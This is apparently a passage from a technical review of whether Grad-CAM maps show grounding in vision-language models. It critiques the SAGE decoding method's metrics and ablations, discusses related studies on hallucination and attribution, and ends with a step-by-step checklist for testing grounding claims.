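The causal contribution of token $t$ at layer $l$ is the share of the lost score that comes back:

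$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A contribution of 1 means restoring this one token recovers the whole score, and 0 means restoring it has no effect. Kumar S and colleagues then measured the IoU between the token's image patch and the box around the described object. If the most influential tokens lay on the object, contribution and IoU would rise together.

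Across 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. It increased slightly in the later layers but stayed weak throughout the encoder. In the example about the lady, one token recovered 71.8% of the score, but its patch had an IoU of 0.049 with her box. Several other highly ranked tokens didn't overlap with the box.

The researchers repeated the test on larger models, corrupting the image either by blurring it or by adding the kind of noise used in diffusion models.

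| Model | Correlation with noise | Correlation with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.001 | −0.002 |

These models did have influential tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the highest contribution among the top tokens averaged 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important without being on the object.

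The IoU measure makes the low correlations hard to interpret. A single patch is much smaller than most boxes, so even a patch entirely inside the box has a low IoU, equal to the patch's area divided by the box's area. A patch inside a box about 20 times its size would have an IoU of 0.049, so the influential token in the example may be on the lady. This limit also varies with the size of the box, which can weaken a correlation calculated across images even if every influential token is on the object. The share of the patch that falls inside the box would be a better measure. The tokens with no overlap are stronger evidence, because box size can't explain an IoU of zero.

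Restoring one token at a time also favours tokens that hold a summary of the image. If a dog covers 30 patches and each holds a little of the evidence, restoring any one of them would recover little of the score. A high-norm token in the background could recover much more, even if its information came from the dog's pixels. A low correlation between influence and location therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the dog's pixels.

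Kumar S and colleagues didn't compute Grad-CAM maps, but there is a close mathematical connection. For small differences between the original and noisy tokens, the change in score from restoring token $t$ is approximately

$$s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{noisy}} \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_{t,k}}\left(z^{\text{original}}_{t,k} - z^{\text{noisy}}_{t,k}\right)$$

with the gradient taken in the noisy run. This approximation uses each token's own gradient and the change in its value. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient and the token's full value, so the two can rank the same tokens quite differently. If influential tokens often lie outside the object, a faithful map at the end of the encoder should have some heat there too, and would lose points for it in a localisation test.

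## Checking grounding while a model writes a caption

If Grad-CAM maps carry information about grounding, a system that acts on them should write more accurate captions. In March 2026, Shukla and Kira applied this idea in SAGE, which adjusts the decoder's attention as the model writes and needs no retraining.

### From a comma to a change in attention

SAGE runs its checks at attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention although they carry little meaning. Shukla and Kira treat punctuation marks and five conjunctions ("and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet") as sinks. For example, if the decoder writes a comma after "a dog beside a bicycle", SAGE runs a check at the comma.

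1. A part-of-speech tagger picks out the nouns and adjectives, here "dog" and "bicycle".
2. SAGE traces the decoder's logit for each concept back to the final-layer features of the vision encoder, which gives one Grad-CAM map per concept.
3. It thresholds the maps and joins the resulting regions into one.
4. It takes the region of the image that the comma attends to in the decoder's middle layers, and computes the IoU of the two regions.
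5. If the IoU is above 0.5, SAGE sharpens the attention around its existing peaks. If not, SAGE spreads the attention more evenly.

Shukla and Kira use the overlap score only to choose between two adjustments, and they say explicitly that it doesn't classify a word as grounded or hallucinated. SAGE can't delete "bicycle" if the photograph doesn't show one, so a check can only affect what the model writes next.

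A high score means the two maps agree, but they can agree on the wrong place. If the model wrote "dog" because of the lead on the handlebars, both maps may highlight the lead, and SAGE will then concentrate attention there. Shukla and Kira list among their limitations that the correction may fail when attention and attribution are both misaligned.

### One region for several concepts

Joining the maps causes a separate problem. Suppose the comma's attention covers 40 image tokens and the map for "dog" covers exactly the same 40. With "dog" alone, the IoU is 1. If the map for "bicycle" adds 60 other tokens, the score becomes

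$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{40}{40+60} = 0.40$$

and SAGE spreads attention that matched the dog perfectly. More generally, if the attention matches one concept of $a$ tokens and the other concepts add $b$ tokens, the score is $a/(a+b)$, which drops below 0.5 as soon as $b$ exceeds $a$. If the tagger works through the whole caption so far, the joined region also grows with every check, and the score will tend to fall as the caption gets longer.

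SAGE can also miss a hallucinated object. Suppose the caption mentions the dog and a frisbee that isn't in the image, and the frisbee's map adds only 5 tokens. After normalisation, even an absent object can produce a region. The score is 40/45 = 0.89, so SAGE sharpens the attention despite the hallucination. Scoring each concept separately would avoid the dilution in both examples, but SAGE would then need a rule for when the scores conflict.

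### Two gaps in the description

The method section and the appendix give opposite ranges for the two scaling factors. In the method section, SAGE multiplies the attention $A$ by $\alpha_1 > 1$ to sharpen it and by $\alpha_2 < 1$ to spread it. In the appendix, Shukla and Kira choose $\alpha_1$ from values between 0.3 and 0.8 and $\alpha_2$ from values between 1.2 and 2.0. They probably swapped the names. But with the appendix's values, the method section's formulas would spread attention when the maps agree and sharpen it when they don't, which is the reverse of what SAGE is meant to do.

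The effect of the multiplication also depends on what $A$ stands for. If $A$ means the raw attention scores before the softmax, multiplying them works as intended. For example, three image tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by 1.8 changes the weights to 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02, and multiplying them by 0.6 gives 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If $A$ means the weights after the softmax, multiplying them all by the same number and rescaling them to sum to one changes nothing. Multiplying only the image tokens' weights would shift attention between the image and the text without sharpening attention within the image. That could plausibly reduce hallucination too, but for a different reason.

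The other gap concerns InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. Their decoders attend to a Q-Former's query tokens, which have no location, so the comma's attention doesn't form a map that SAGE could compare with Grad-CAM's. One solution would be to combine the decoder's attention to each query, $a_q$, with that query's attention to each patch inside the Q-Former, $c_{q,i}$:

$$m_i = \sum_q a_q\,c_{q,i}$$

It's unclear whether SAGE does this. InstructBLIP is one of the models on which SAGE does best, so if the overlap has no spatial meaning in that model, something else must cause the improvement.

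### Hallucination rates on five models

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects named in a caption with the objects people labelled in the image. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. Shukla and Kira measured both on 500 COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." They averaged the results over length limits of 256 and 512 tokens.

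They compared SAGE with six other methods for reducing hallucination, but their results tables have no row for the unmodified models. Two other papers report hallucination rates for the unmodified models under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. *OPERA* (2023) covers four of the models, using the same prompt and 500 images from the same collection. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers Qwen2-VL and gives second figures for LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra. The table shows CHAIR-S in per cent.

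| Model | Unmodified | SAGE without Grad-CAM | SAGE | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0–50.0 | 47.4 | 21.3 | 25.7 |
| Shikra | 53.4–55.8 | 50.8 | 24.3 | 24.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.4 | 38.3 | 21.1 | 20.1 |

SAGE's rate is below the unmodified rate on every model, though the image samples differ. Its results against the other methods are more mixed. With 500 captions, a rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gaps of a point or less on Shikra, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL could easily be due to chance. Shukla and Kira's headline figure, an average improvement of 10.65% over the best competitor, counts three losses as gains. Two are in the table, and the third is CHAIR-I on Qwen2-VL. Correcting the signs lowers the average to about 7.5%.

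The method that beats SAGE on Qwen2-VL, from *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, also uses gradients. It combines attention weights with their gradients to measure how strongly each earlier output word influences the next one. It rejects candidate words for which this influence is too low, so unlike SAGE, it can stop a doubtful word before it enters the caption.

**Length limits.** For LLaVA-1.5, Shukla and Kira's table of settings lists a CHAIR-S of 29.7% at the 512-token limit, with the same scaling factors as in the main results. If both tables used the same images, the main results' average of 21.3% would require a rate of only 12.9% at 256 tokens. Such a large difference between the two limits would be odd, because Yang and colleagues' unmodified LLaVA-1.5 captions average 101 words, and a 256-token limit should cut off few of them. The tables may have used different images.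 For Qwen2-VL, CHAIR-S at 512 tokens is 27.3%, practically the same as the 27.4% that Yang and colleagues report for the unmodified model, although CHAIR-I is lower (6.4% against 8.6%).

Shorter captions can lower CHAIR scores without any improvement in grounding. *OPERA* reports that unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scores 45.0% with a limit of 512 tokens and 20.6% with a limit of 64. The second score is slightly better than SAGE's. Yang and colleagues found that OWL, another method that adjusts attention, cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 50.0% to 26.2%, but the average caption also shrank from 101 words to 69.

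There is some evidence that SAGE doesn't work this way. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures coverage (the share of labelled objects that a caption mentions), LLaVA-1.5 covered 57.2% with SAGE. Yang and colleagues report 51.0% for the unmodified model. CHAIR-I was 6.9% with SAGE and 7.8% without it, a much smaller difference than on COCO. SAGE may have reduced Qwen2-VL's coverage, which was 61.5% with SAGE and 68.4% without it. Shukla and Kira also asked Gemini 3 Pro to grade captions of 100 images from 0 to 10. For LLaVA-1.5, SAGE scored 6.9 for accuracy and 6.6 for detail, while the better of the two methods they compared it with scored 5.6 and 5.9.

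CHAIR recognises only COCO's 80 object categories (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*). In one of Shukla and Kira's examples, LLaVA-1.5 without SAGE described a view through a window of "a person walking their dog". With SAGE, it described a wooden-framed mirror and a brick wall. Because COCO's categories include person and dog but not mirror or wall, the CHAIR score would have improved even if the mirror had been imaginary.

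SAGE adds 10.8% to the decoding time on average, and Grad-CAM accounts for 7.6 of those percentage points. Each concept needs its own gradient calculation, so the added time rises with the number of concepts as well as the number of checks. Shukla and Kira also note that SAGE is a poor fit for most question answering, because short answers may contain no punctuation or conjunction to trigger a check, and that the tagger may struggle with ambiguous or abstract phrases.

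### What the ablation removes

Without Grad-CAM, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object rises from 21.3% to 47.4%, and roughly doubles on the other models too. Shukla and Kira conclude that Grad-CAM gives a more reliable grounding signal than attention alone.

But the version without Grad-CAM also uses a different decision rule. It has no second map to compare with, so it compares the attended region with the area of the image, again with a threshold of 0.5. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so the threshold is 288 tokens. Attention focused on a dog that covers 40 tokens falls below that, so this version would spread it. It would sharpen only attention scattered over more than half of the image. On this reading, the rule penalises the focused attention that a grounded word should have.

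The area rule itself seems to increase hallucination. MiniGPT-4 hallucinates in 31.8% of captions when unmodified and in 49.6% under the area rule. Qwen2-VL's rate rises from 27.4% to 38.3%. Much of the gap in the ablation may therefore be due to harm from the area rule. On MiniGPT-4, replacing Grad-CAM with the area rule raises the rate by 25.8 points, but the full method's rate is only 8.0 points lower than the unmodified model's.

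The timing of the checks matters nearly as much as Grad-CAM. When Shukla and Kira ran the adjustment every ten tokens instead of at punctuation and conjunctions, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 39.4%. The rates for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL were 39.9% and 34.6%, again higher than in the unmodified models. Their explanation is that a comma or an "and" marks where a caption moves to a new idea, which is a good moment to verify the last one. Another possibility is that disturbing the attention at those points helps regardless of what the map shows.

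Running SAGE with uninformative maps could separate the two explanations. SAGE would still run at the usual commas, but with a random map, a Grad-CAM map with its squares shuffled, or a map for a word that isn't in the caption. If the hallucination rate stayed near 21%, the content of the map would not matter. Shukla and Kira report no such test.

The results are also sensitive to the strength of the adjustment. Across the six pairs of factors Shukla and Kira tried, LLaVA-1.5's rate ranged from 29.7% to 39.7% and Qwen2-VL's from 27.3% to 41.7%, although they call SAGE robust to moderate changes. Lowering the sharpening factor from 1.8 to 1.2 raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 29.7% to 37.9%. To switch off one of the two adjustments, they set its factor to 0. Multiplying raw scores by 0 makes the attention uniform, whereas a factor of 1 would leave it unchanged. If they actually multiplied by 0,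 the poor results for sharpening alone and spreading alone (55% to 59% on LLaVA-1.5) don't show that SAGE needs both.

Shukla and Kira compared attention maps with human-drawn boxes on 500 images and found the best match in the decoder's middle layers, which is why SAGE uses those layers. They didn't compare the Grad-CAM maps with the boxes, although SAGE treats the Grad-CAM maps as the reference. The attention maps they tested came from the concept words, such as "dog", while SAGE uses the attention of the comma after the word. So neither of the two maps used in the overlap score has been compared with the objects in the image.

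### When irrelevant maps work as well

The worry about uninformative maps arose earlier in visual question answering. HINT, a training method from 2019, uses gradients to rank image regions by their influence on the answer, and trains the model to match this ranking to the regions that people consider important. It considerably improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose most common answers differ between training and testing, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

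In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. They also tested SCR, a related method that penalises a model when unimportant regions influence the correct answer more than important ones do.

| Regions used in training | HINT, accuracy (%) | SCR, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
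| Relevant, chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. With HINT, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, and Shrestha and colleagues infer that the extra objective made the model forget the answer patterns it had memorised. A penalty that used no image regions and pushed every answer's score towards zero reached 48.9%. Models trained with the relevant regions based their correct answers on the right region more often than the other variants did, but only 29.8% of the time for HINT. This improvement in grounding made no difference to accuracy.

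Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests are unfair to grounding methods. The models in this line of work receive a list of detected objects instead of the photograph, and in Reich and Schultz's data the list contained all the necessary objects for only 30% of the training questions. They added the missing objects during training and tested on questions whose objects were all present. VisFIS, a later method of the same type, then raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% when the answer patterns shifted. With less precisely matched regions it reached 66.4%, so the content of the guidance mattered once the model had the necessary evidence.

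SAGE doesn't train the model, so it can't work by making the model forget. But other methods that act during decoding have failed similar tests. Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time on a degraded input, such as a noisy image, and subtracts the resulting logits to try to remove words that don't depend on the picture. Bendre and colleagues replaced this subtraction with random noise of the same size. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S was 57.2% with contrastive decoding, 51.4% with the noise and 50.0% with greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already matched contrastive decoding's results on POPE with adjustments unrelated to hallucination.

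Random changes to attention can be harmless too. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), replacing the attention scores in layers 18 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5 with noise raised accuracy on POPE from 74.4% to 75.0%. The test used short answers rather than captions, but it shows that a small gain after changing attention need not come from better grounding.

The closest thing to the missing control comes from a different method with the same acronym. In *SAGE: Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis*, Song and Yoo (2026) push the decoder's attention towards a chosen region of the image without using Grad-CAM. Their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, from 44.0% to 54.6%. Using the same number of randomly chosen image tokens gave 43.1%, so the content of the region clearly mattered in this case.

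The region didn't have to match the question, however. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, regions chosen by comparing patches with the question raised TextVQA accuracy from 55.5% to 61.9%. Accuracy rose to 61.9% and 61.5% with regions from two encoders that never received the question and only marked what stood out in the image. A random map alone would therefore be too weak a control for Shukla and Kira's method, because Grad-CAM might help merely by pointing to prominent objects. Ruling that out would require a map for the wrong word.

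### Checking each object as the model names it

No independent replication of Shukla and Kira's results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Yang and colleagues cite SAGE but don't test it. Their method checks each object as soon as the model names it. A small classifier uses the attention each head gives to the image and to the first token of the sequence, which acts as an attention sink, to estimate the risk that the object is hallucinated. If the risk is high, the method deletes the word, blocks it and its synonyms, and has the model rewrite the caption from that point.

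On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR-S from 50.0% to 34.8% without shortening the captions. A stricter threshold lowered it to 13.4% but also reduced coverage on AMBER from 51.0% to 38.2%. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on CHAIR's own labels, which gives it an advantage on that metric. A fixed version, tested on another set of 4,500 images without retraining, reduced the share of captions that named an object known to be absent from 8.9% to 7.9%.

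They also tested whether the attention signal depends on the object. For 180 correctly named objects, they masked either the object or another area of the same size, and kept the caption fixed. In one head, masking the object instead of the other area lowered attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206 and raised attention to the sink. In another, it lowered attention to the sink and raised attention to the recent text. Because the heads respond in opposite directions, averaging them loses information. A classifier that kept the heads separate ranked a hallucinated mention as riskier than a grounded one 93.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the average attention to the image.

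## Tests to run before accepting a grounding claim

A Grad-CAM map can look convincing even when the photograph doesn't contain the named object, or when the model answers incorrectly despite the map highlighting the right object.

### When the named thing is absent

Because of normalisation, the heatmap for "frisbee" can have a bright spot even when the photograph shows no frisbee. A reader therefore needs separate evidence that the concept is present, and the model's own score may be poor evidence of this.

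In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tested how CLIP scores parts, such as a bird's beak or a building's columns. For each part, they chose one class strongly associated with it and another that lacks it. They drew three random sets of images: the first class with the part visible, the first class with the part not visible, and the second class. They repeated the draw ten times and compared CLIP's average score for the part's name across the three sets.

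| Dataset | Part visible | Part not visible, same class | Other class | Comparisons where the set without the part scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40 |

The score drops when the class changes but barely changes when the part disappears. On CUB, it performs no better than chance. A high score for "beak" mostly indicates that the picture shows the right kind of bird.

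Some of this may come from how the photos are framed. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. Parts are also a hard case, since CLIP probably separates a whole dog from no dog more easily than a tail from no tail. But the researchers' own fix, which keeps only the share of the score from attention heads that tend to point at the object, didn't help much. With it, an image with the part outscored one without it 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 49% to 55% for the full score.

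If CLIP's score for "beak" depends on feathers, a faithful Grad-CAM map will highlight feathers in both kinds of image.

Few studies directly test Grad-CAM with words for objects absent from the image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), which calls the problem object attribution hallucination, notes that the usual hallucination benchmarks test models' answers to questions about images, but not their attribution maps. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a test on COCO that rejected maps with a low peak, but it covered only categories that a convolutional classifier had predicted.

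An empty string is a useful extreme test because it names nothing. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), which introduced CLIP Surgery, Li, Wang and colleagues compared CLIP's patch vectors with the vector for an empty string. The resulting map looked much like the noise in the maps for real labels. They also measured how much hotter Grad-CAM's maps were on the object than on the background, on a scale from −100 to 100. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, the background was hotter on all four datasets, with differences from −11.05 on ImageNet photographs to −18.91 on COCO. With a convolutional encoder, ResNet-50, the object was hotter, but only by 0.76 to 1.89. The objects were in the picture in all of these measurements. Since the background can be hotter even then, heat there can't show that an object is missing.

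An answer can also depend on something being absent from the image. *What is Missing?* (2026) trains a small network to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, integrated gradients highlighted only pixels of other colours and did not show that a green one would have changed the result. This was a toy model, and the experiment didn't test Grad-CAM. But when LLaVA answers "No" to "Is there a dog in the image?", it isn't clear what a correct map should highlight, and there is no bounding box for computing a localisation score.

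### How much researchers read into a few maps

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, tried Grad-CAM with a concept absent from the image. They gave CLIP's ViT-L/14 a picture of a green circle and a red square and the prompt "a green square". The heat was split between the two shapes. They conclude that CLIP detects colour and shape as separate features and fails to bind them to one object.

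They discuss maps for four prompts on two images and give no score for any map. In the other absent or difficult case, "a dog behind a pot", the heat scattered over the dog, the pot and the background. They infer from these examples that CLIP's representations lack robust binding and that CLIP can't ground relational language.

The "green square" map has a simpler explanation. A green object and a square object each plausibly raise CLIP's score, so a map that highlights both would accurately show what contributed to the score. Such a map would fit both a binding failure and a model that correctly represents the absence of a green square but still assigns a higher score for a partial match. Comparing CLIP's scores for "a green square" and "a red square" would help distinguish these two cases, as would a map for "a blue triangle", which matches neither shape.

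The method as described takes activations from the final feed-forward layer and averages the gradient over image locations, which in CLIP should give a blank map. Since the published maps aren't blank, the code probably did something else, such as including the CLS token in the average. In that case, the highlighted tokens had no effect on the score. It is also unclear which score was differentiated, because one passage describes the gradient of a probability and another describes the gradient of a similarity.

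Later in the same paper, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues find that the activation maps of individual neurons are often poorly centred on the shapes. They suggest that attention has mixed information between tokens, and that background tokens may store information about the whole image. This could also explain the scattered heat in "a dog behind a pot", even if the model understands "behind". They support their wider argument about binding with a separate analysis of neurons, which found a weak correlation that they say needs further study.

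Xu and colleagues also rely heavily on a few images. They describe two kinds of hallucination, in which the model focuses either on an object that resembles the target or on an irrelevant region. Their figure illustrates each with one image.

### Right place, wrong answer

A model can attend to the correct region and still misread it. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) studied this with TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Each question has a box around the text that answers it. When the box covered less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% of questions correctly, compared with 50.7% when it covered at least 5%. Giving the model an enlarged crop of the box along with the original photograph raised accuracy on the small boxes to 70.0%. InstructBLIP improved more, from 21.8% to 69.6%.

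The crop enlarges the text and also shows the model where to look, so this result alone doesn't identify the problem. To check whether the models had already found the text, the researchers measured attention from the start of the answer to each part of the image. They divided it by the attention under a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image", to discount regions that attract attention whatever the question. They then compared the total inside the answer's box with the average for same-sized boxes across the image.

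In all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested this way, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They conclude that the models can locate the relevant region even when they can't identify what is in it.

"Know where to look" slightly overstates the result. Most boxes of the same size contain no writing, so a model that attended to any text when asked about text would also get a ratio above 1. A comparison with boxes around other writing in the same photograph would be stricter. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers used the models' own maps to choose the crop. With attention weighted by its gradient, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 56.1%, compared with at most 49.4% when three outside models (SAM, YOLO and CLIP) were used to choose the crop. The maps evidently contained useful information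 about location, including for questions the model had been getting wrong. However, they were attention maps, not Grad-CAM maps from the end of the vision encoder.

A model can also encode the right information and then fail to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. They tested whether a model that calls a red traffic light green still has "red" encoded anywhere in its image tokens.

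In these models the image comes before the question, so the image tokens can't contain information from the question. At each layer of the decoder, the researchers passed the image tokens inside the object's box through the decoder's output weights, which rank every word in the vocabulary. They counted how many rival words, such as other colours, ranked below the correct one. A simple classifier used the counts from all the layers to decide whether the tokens held evidence of the attribute, and a second classifier checked for the object itself. Together, the classifiers separated true from false attributes with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

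The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can be wrong, the researchers also computed a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing. If $M$ is the probe's result on the original image and $M_-$ its result on the noisy one, both for questions the model got wrong, the share of errors with usable evidence is at least

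$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}$$

This assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise has only weakened it. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors, and the bound is 77.5%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The decoder can't necessarily use information that a probe can extract. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing the attention from every text token to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The distinction between the two groups therefore has some practical meaning, but about three-quarters of the errors in the first group remained despite the added attention.

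Neither study scores Grad-CAM maps, but their results imply that the maps for "red" and "green" would probably both fall on the traffic light, so a localisation score would count the wrong answer as well grounded. For a colour or a material, the right location is only a small part of the evidence needed to show grounding.

### A procedure, in order

The following steps begin with the cheapest checks. The last column gives the usual meaning of a failure.

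| Step | Result that counts against the claim | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the layer, tensor, target score, weighting and threshold | One of them is unknown | The map may have no connection with the word or the score |
| 2. Compare with a uniform map and a centred one | They score about as well | The size or position of the boxes explains the result |
| 3. Swap in a wrong word and an absent word | The heat stays on the dog | The map isn't specific to the word |
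| 4. Randomise the model's weights | The map hardly changes | The map reflects the image or the architecture, not what the model learned |
| 5. Repeat at adjacent layers | The heat leaves the dog | The claim depends on the choice of layer |
| 6. Mask the hottest region, then an equal region elsewhere | The two masks have the same effect | The map doesn't identify what the answer depended on |
| 7. Report every image | Good maps are a minority | The published examples aren't typical |

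**Recording the settings.** Wall and colleagues want authors to specify the feature representation, gradient target, token handling, aggregation and method of rebuilding the grid. Recording each map's highest value before normalisation also helps. If that value is exactly zero in every image, the score doesn't depend on the chosen tensor. A very small value suggests that normalisation has magnified a negligible signal.

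**Simple baselines.** A stricter baseline than a uniform or centred map is the "dog" map from a different photograph, scored against the dog's box in the photograph being tested. This baseline keeps any patterns the maps share across the dataset but removes the link to the dog in the tested photograph.

**Wrong and absent words.** A wrong word names something the region could be mistaken for, such as "cat" for a dog. An absent word, such as "piano", has no counterpart in the picture. In a model that writes text, the researcher should put each word in the same place in the same caption, so that only the target word changes. Some methods can't pass this test because their maps don't depend on the text. Zhao and colleagues point this out for raw attention and attention rollout in CLIP's image encoder when they compare maps for the same image with two texts.

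Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher has 100 photographs of dogs beside bicycles, with no cats, and each dog's box covers a quarter of the image. The average share of heat inside the box is:

| Map | Share of heat inside the dog's box |
|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.62 |
| "cat" | 0.58 |
| Uniform | 0.25 |

The share for "dog" is 0.37 higher than the uniform map's, which would suggest good grounding on its own, but the share for the wrong word, "cat", is 0.33 higher. About 89% of the apparent grounding (0.33/0.37) therefore remains when the word is wrong, and only 0.04 is specific to "dog". If the difference between the two words has a standard deviation of 0.2 across photographs, the average of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.02, so even its sign is only moderately certain.

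A third word helps explain the result. If the map for "bicycle" has 0.15 of its heat in the dog's box, the maps respond to the text, and the researcher can claim that animal words direct heat to the animal. If it has 0.55 there, the heat goes to the dog whatever the word, perhaps because the dog is the most prominent thing in the picture.

The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" can look alike even when the model tells the two apart. Fur and four legs may raise both logits, while something smaller, such as the muzzle, decides between them. The logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat" is then a better target. Because Grad-CAM's weights are gradients, the map for this difference before the ReLU is just the raw "dog" map minus the raw "cat" map. The researcher has to subtract before normalising, because normalising each map would hide any difference in strength between them.

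The map for the absent word has to be read differently because the word has no correct location in the image. The normalised map shows where heat goes by default, and the raw values show how strong a map can be when the object isn't there. If "piano" produces raw heat as strong as "dog" does, a strong map isn't evidence that the object is present. For CLIP, the empty string gives a second default map with very little extra computation.

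**Random weights.** In a model that writes text, it makes sense to randomise the decoder and the vision encoder separately. The word affects the map only through the decoder's gradients, so if the map for "dog" stays much the same after the decoder is randomised, it depends little on the word.

One backward pass yields the gradients at every layer, so the fifth step takes almost no extra compute. Layers hold different information, so some variation in scores is normal, and the researcher should report the range instead of the best score. Without independent data for choosing a layer, the researcher can also average over all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' results table, using the average of all layers to choose the crop changed TextVQA accuracy by about one percentage point at most, although in the text they report a drop of 3.5 points for the gradient-weighted version.

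**Masking.** The researcher covers the hottest region of the map, keeps the caption fixed and measures how far the log-probability of "dog" falls at its first mention. The researcher then repeats the test with a mask of the same size and shape over another region, ideally one with similar detail, since covering plain sky changes the picture less. If both masks lower the log-probability equally, the model may be responding to the masking itself. If neither lowers it, the model may have predicted the word from the text, or the image may contain the same evidence in two places. If the second mask lowers it more, the map is wrong about this image.

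This step would also expose heat in a dead zone like the one in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' version of VGG-16, because masking only pixels inside the zone would not change the score at all. Every method they tested except HiResCAM highlighted that zone. They hope their two image sets will become a standard check for explanation methods.

A third mask, over the whole dog, is worth adding to test whether the model's prediction depends on the dog. Masking the hottest region only tests whether the map correctly identifies a region that affects the prediction. If "dog" stays just as probable with the whole dog covered, the word isn't grounded in this photograph, even if the map looks good.

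A grounding claim should report results for all the images tested, because chance can produce enough good examples to fill a figure. If a map's peak lands on the object a quarter of the time by chance, about five of 20 photographs will have a peak in the right place. Choosing the photographs before making any maps prevents selecting only the successes, as does publishing the full distribution of scores, including blank maps and images where the concept is absent. When a system acts on the maps, as Shukla and Kira's does, the test should also run the wrong-word and random maps through the whole system.

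### When another method serves better

Several of these steps don't need a heatmap, so making one may be unnecessary. Changing an object is a more direct test of whether a word depends on it. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) does this for hallucinated answers by Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, such as "Yes, there is a backpack in the image". It identifies a region that may have misled the model, removes it, and tracks how the score for the corrected answer changes. A heatmap can still suggest which regions to test by removing them.

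Editing a photograph convincingly is harder than masking it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, used AI models to plan and make edits that changed an object's surface, surroundings or material but not its outline. After human checks, they kept 2,146 of 48,423 edited images, or 4.4%. Masks are cruder, but researchers can apply them to every image.

A trained segmentation model such as SAM 3 is better than Grad-CAM for finding the dog. SAM 3 also estimates whether the concept is in the image, so it can return no mask, whereas a normalised heatmap almost always highlights something. That makes SAM 3 suitable for checking a caption. But its mask is evidence about the photograph and can't show why LLaVA wrote "dog".

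These models also need a wrong-word test, and Liang and colleagues provide one. They painted a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern and asked for "giraffe", put a teddy bear in the snow and asked for "polar bear", and turned an aeroplane into cloud and asked for "real airplane". The table shows how often each system accepted the misleading phrase, as a percentage.

| System | New surface | New surroundings | New material | All |
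|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
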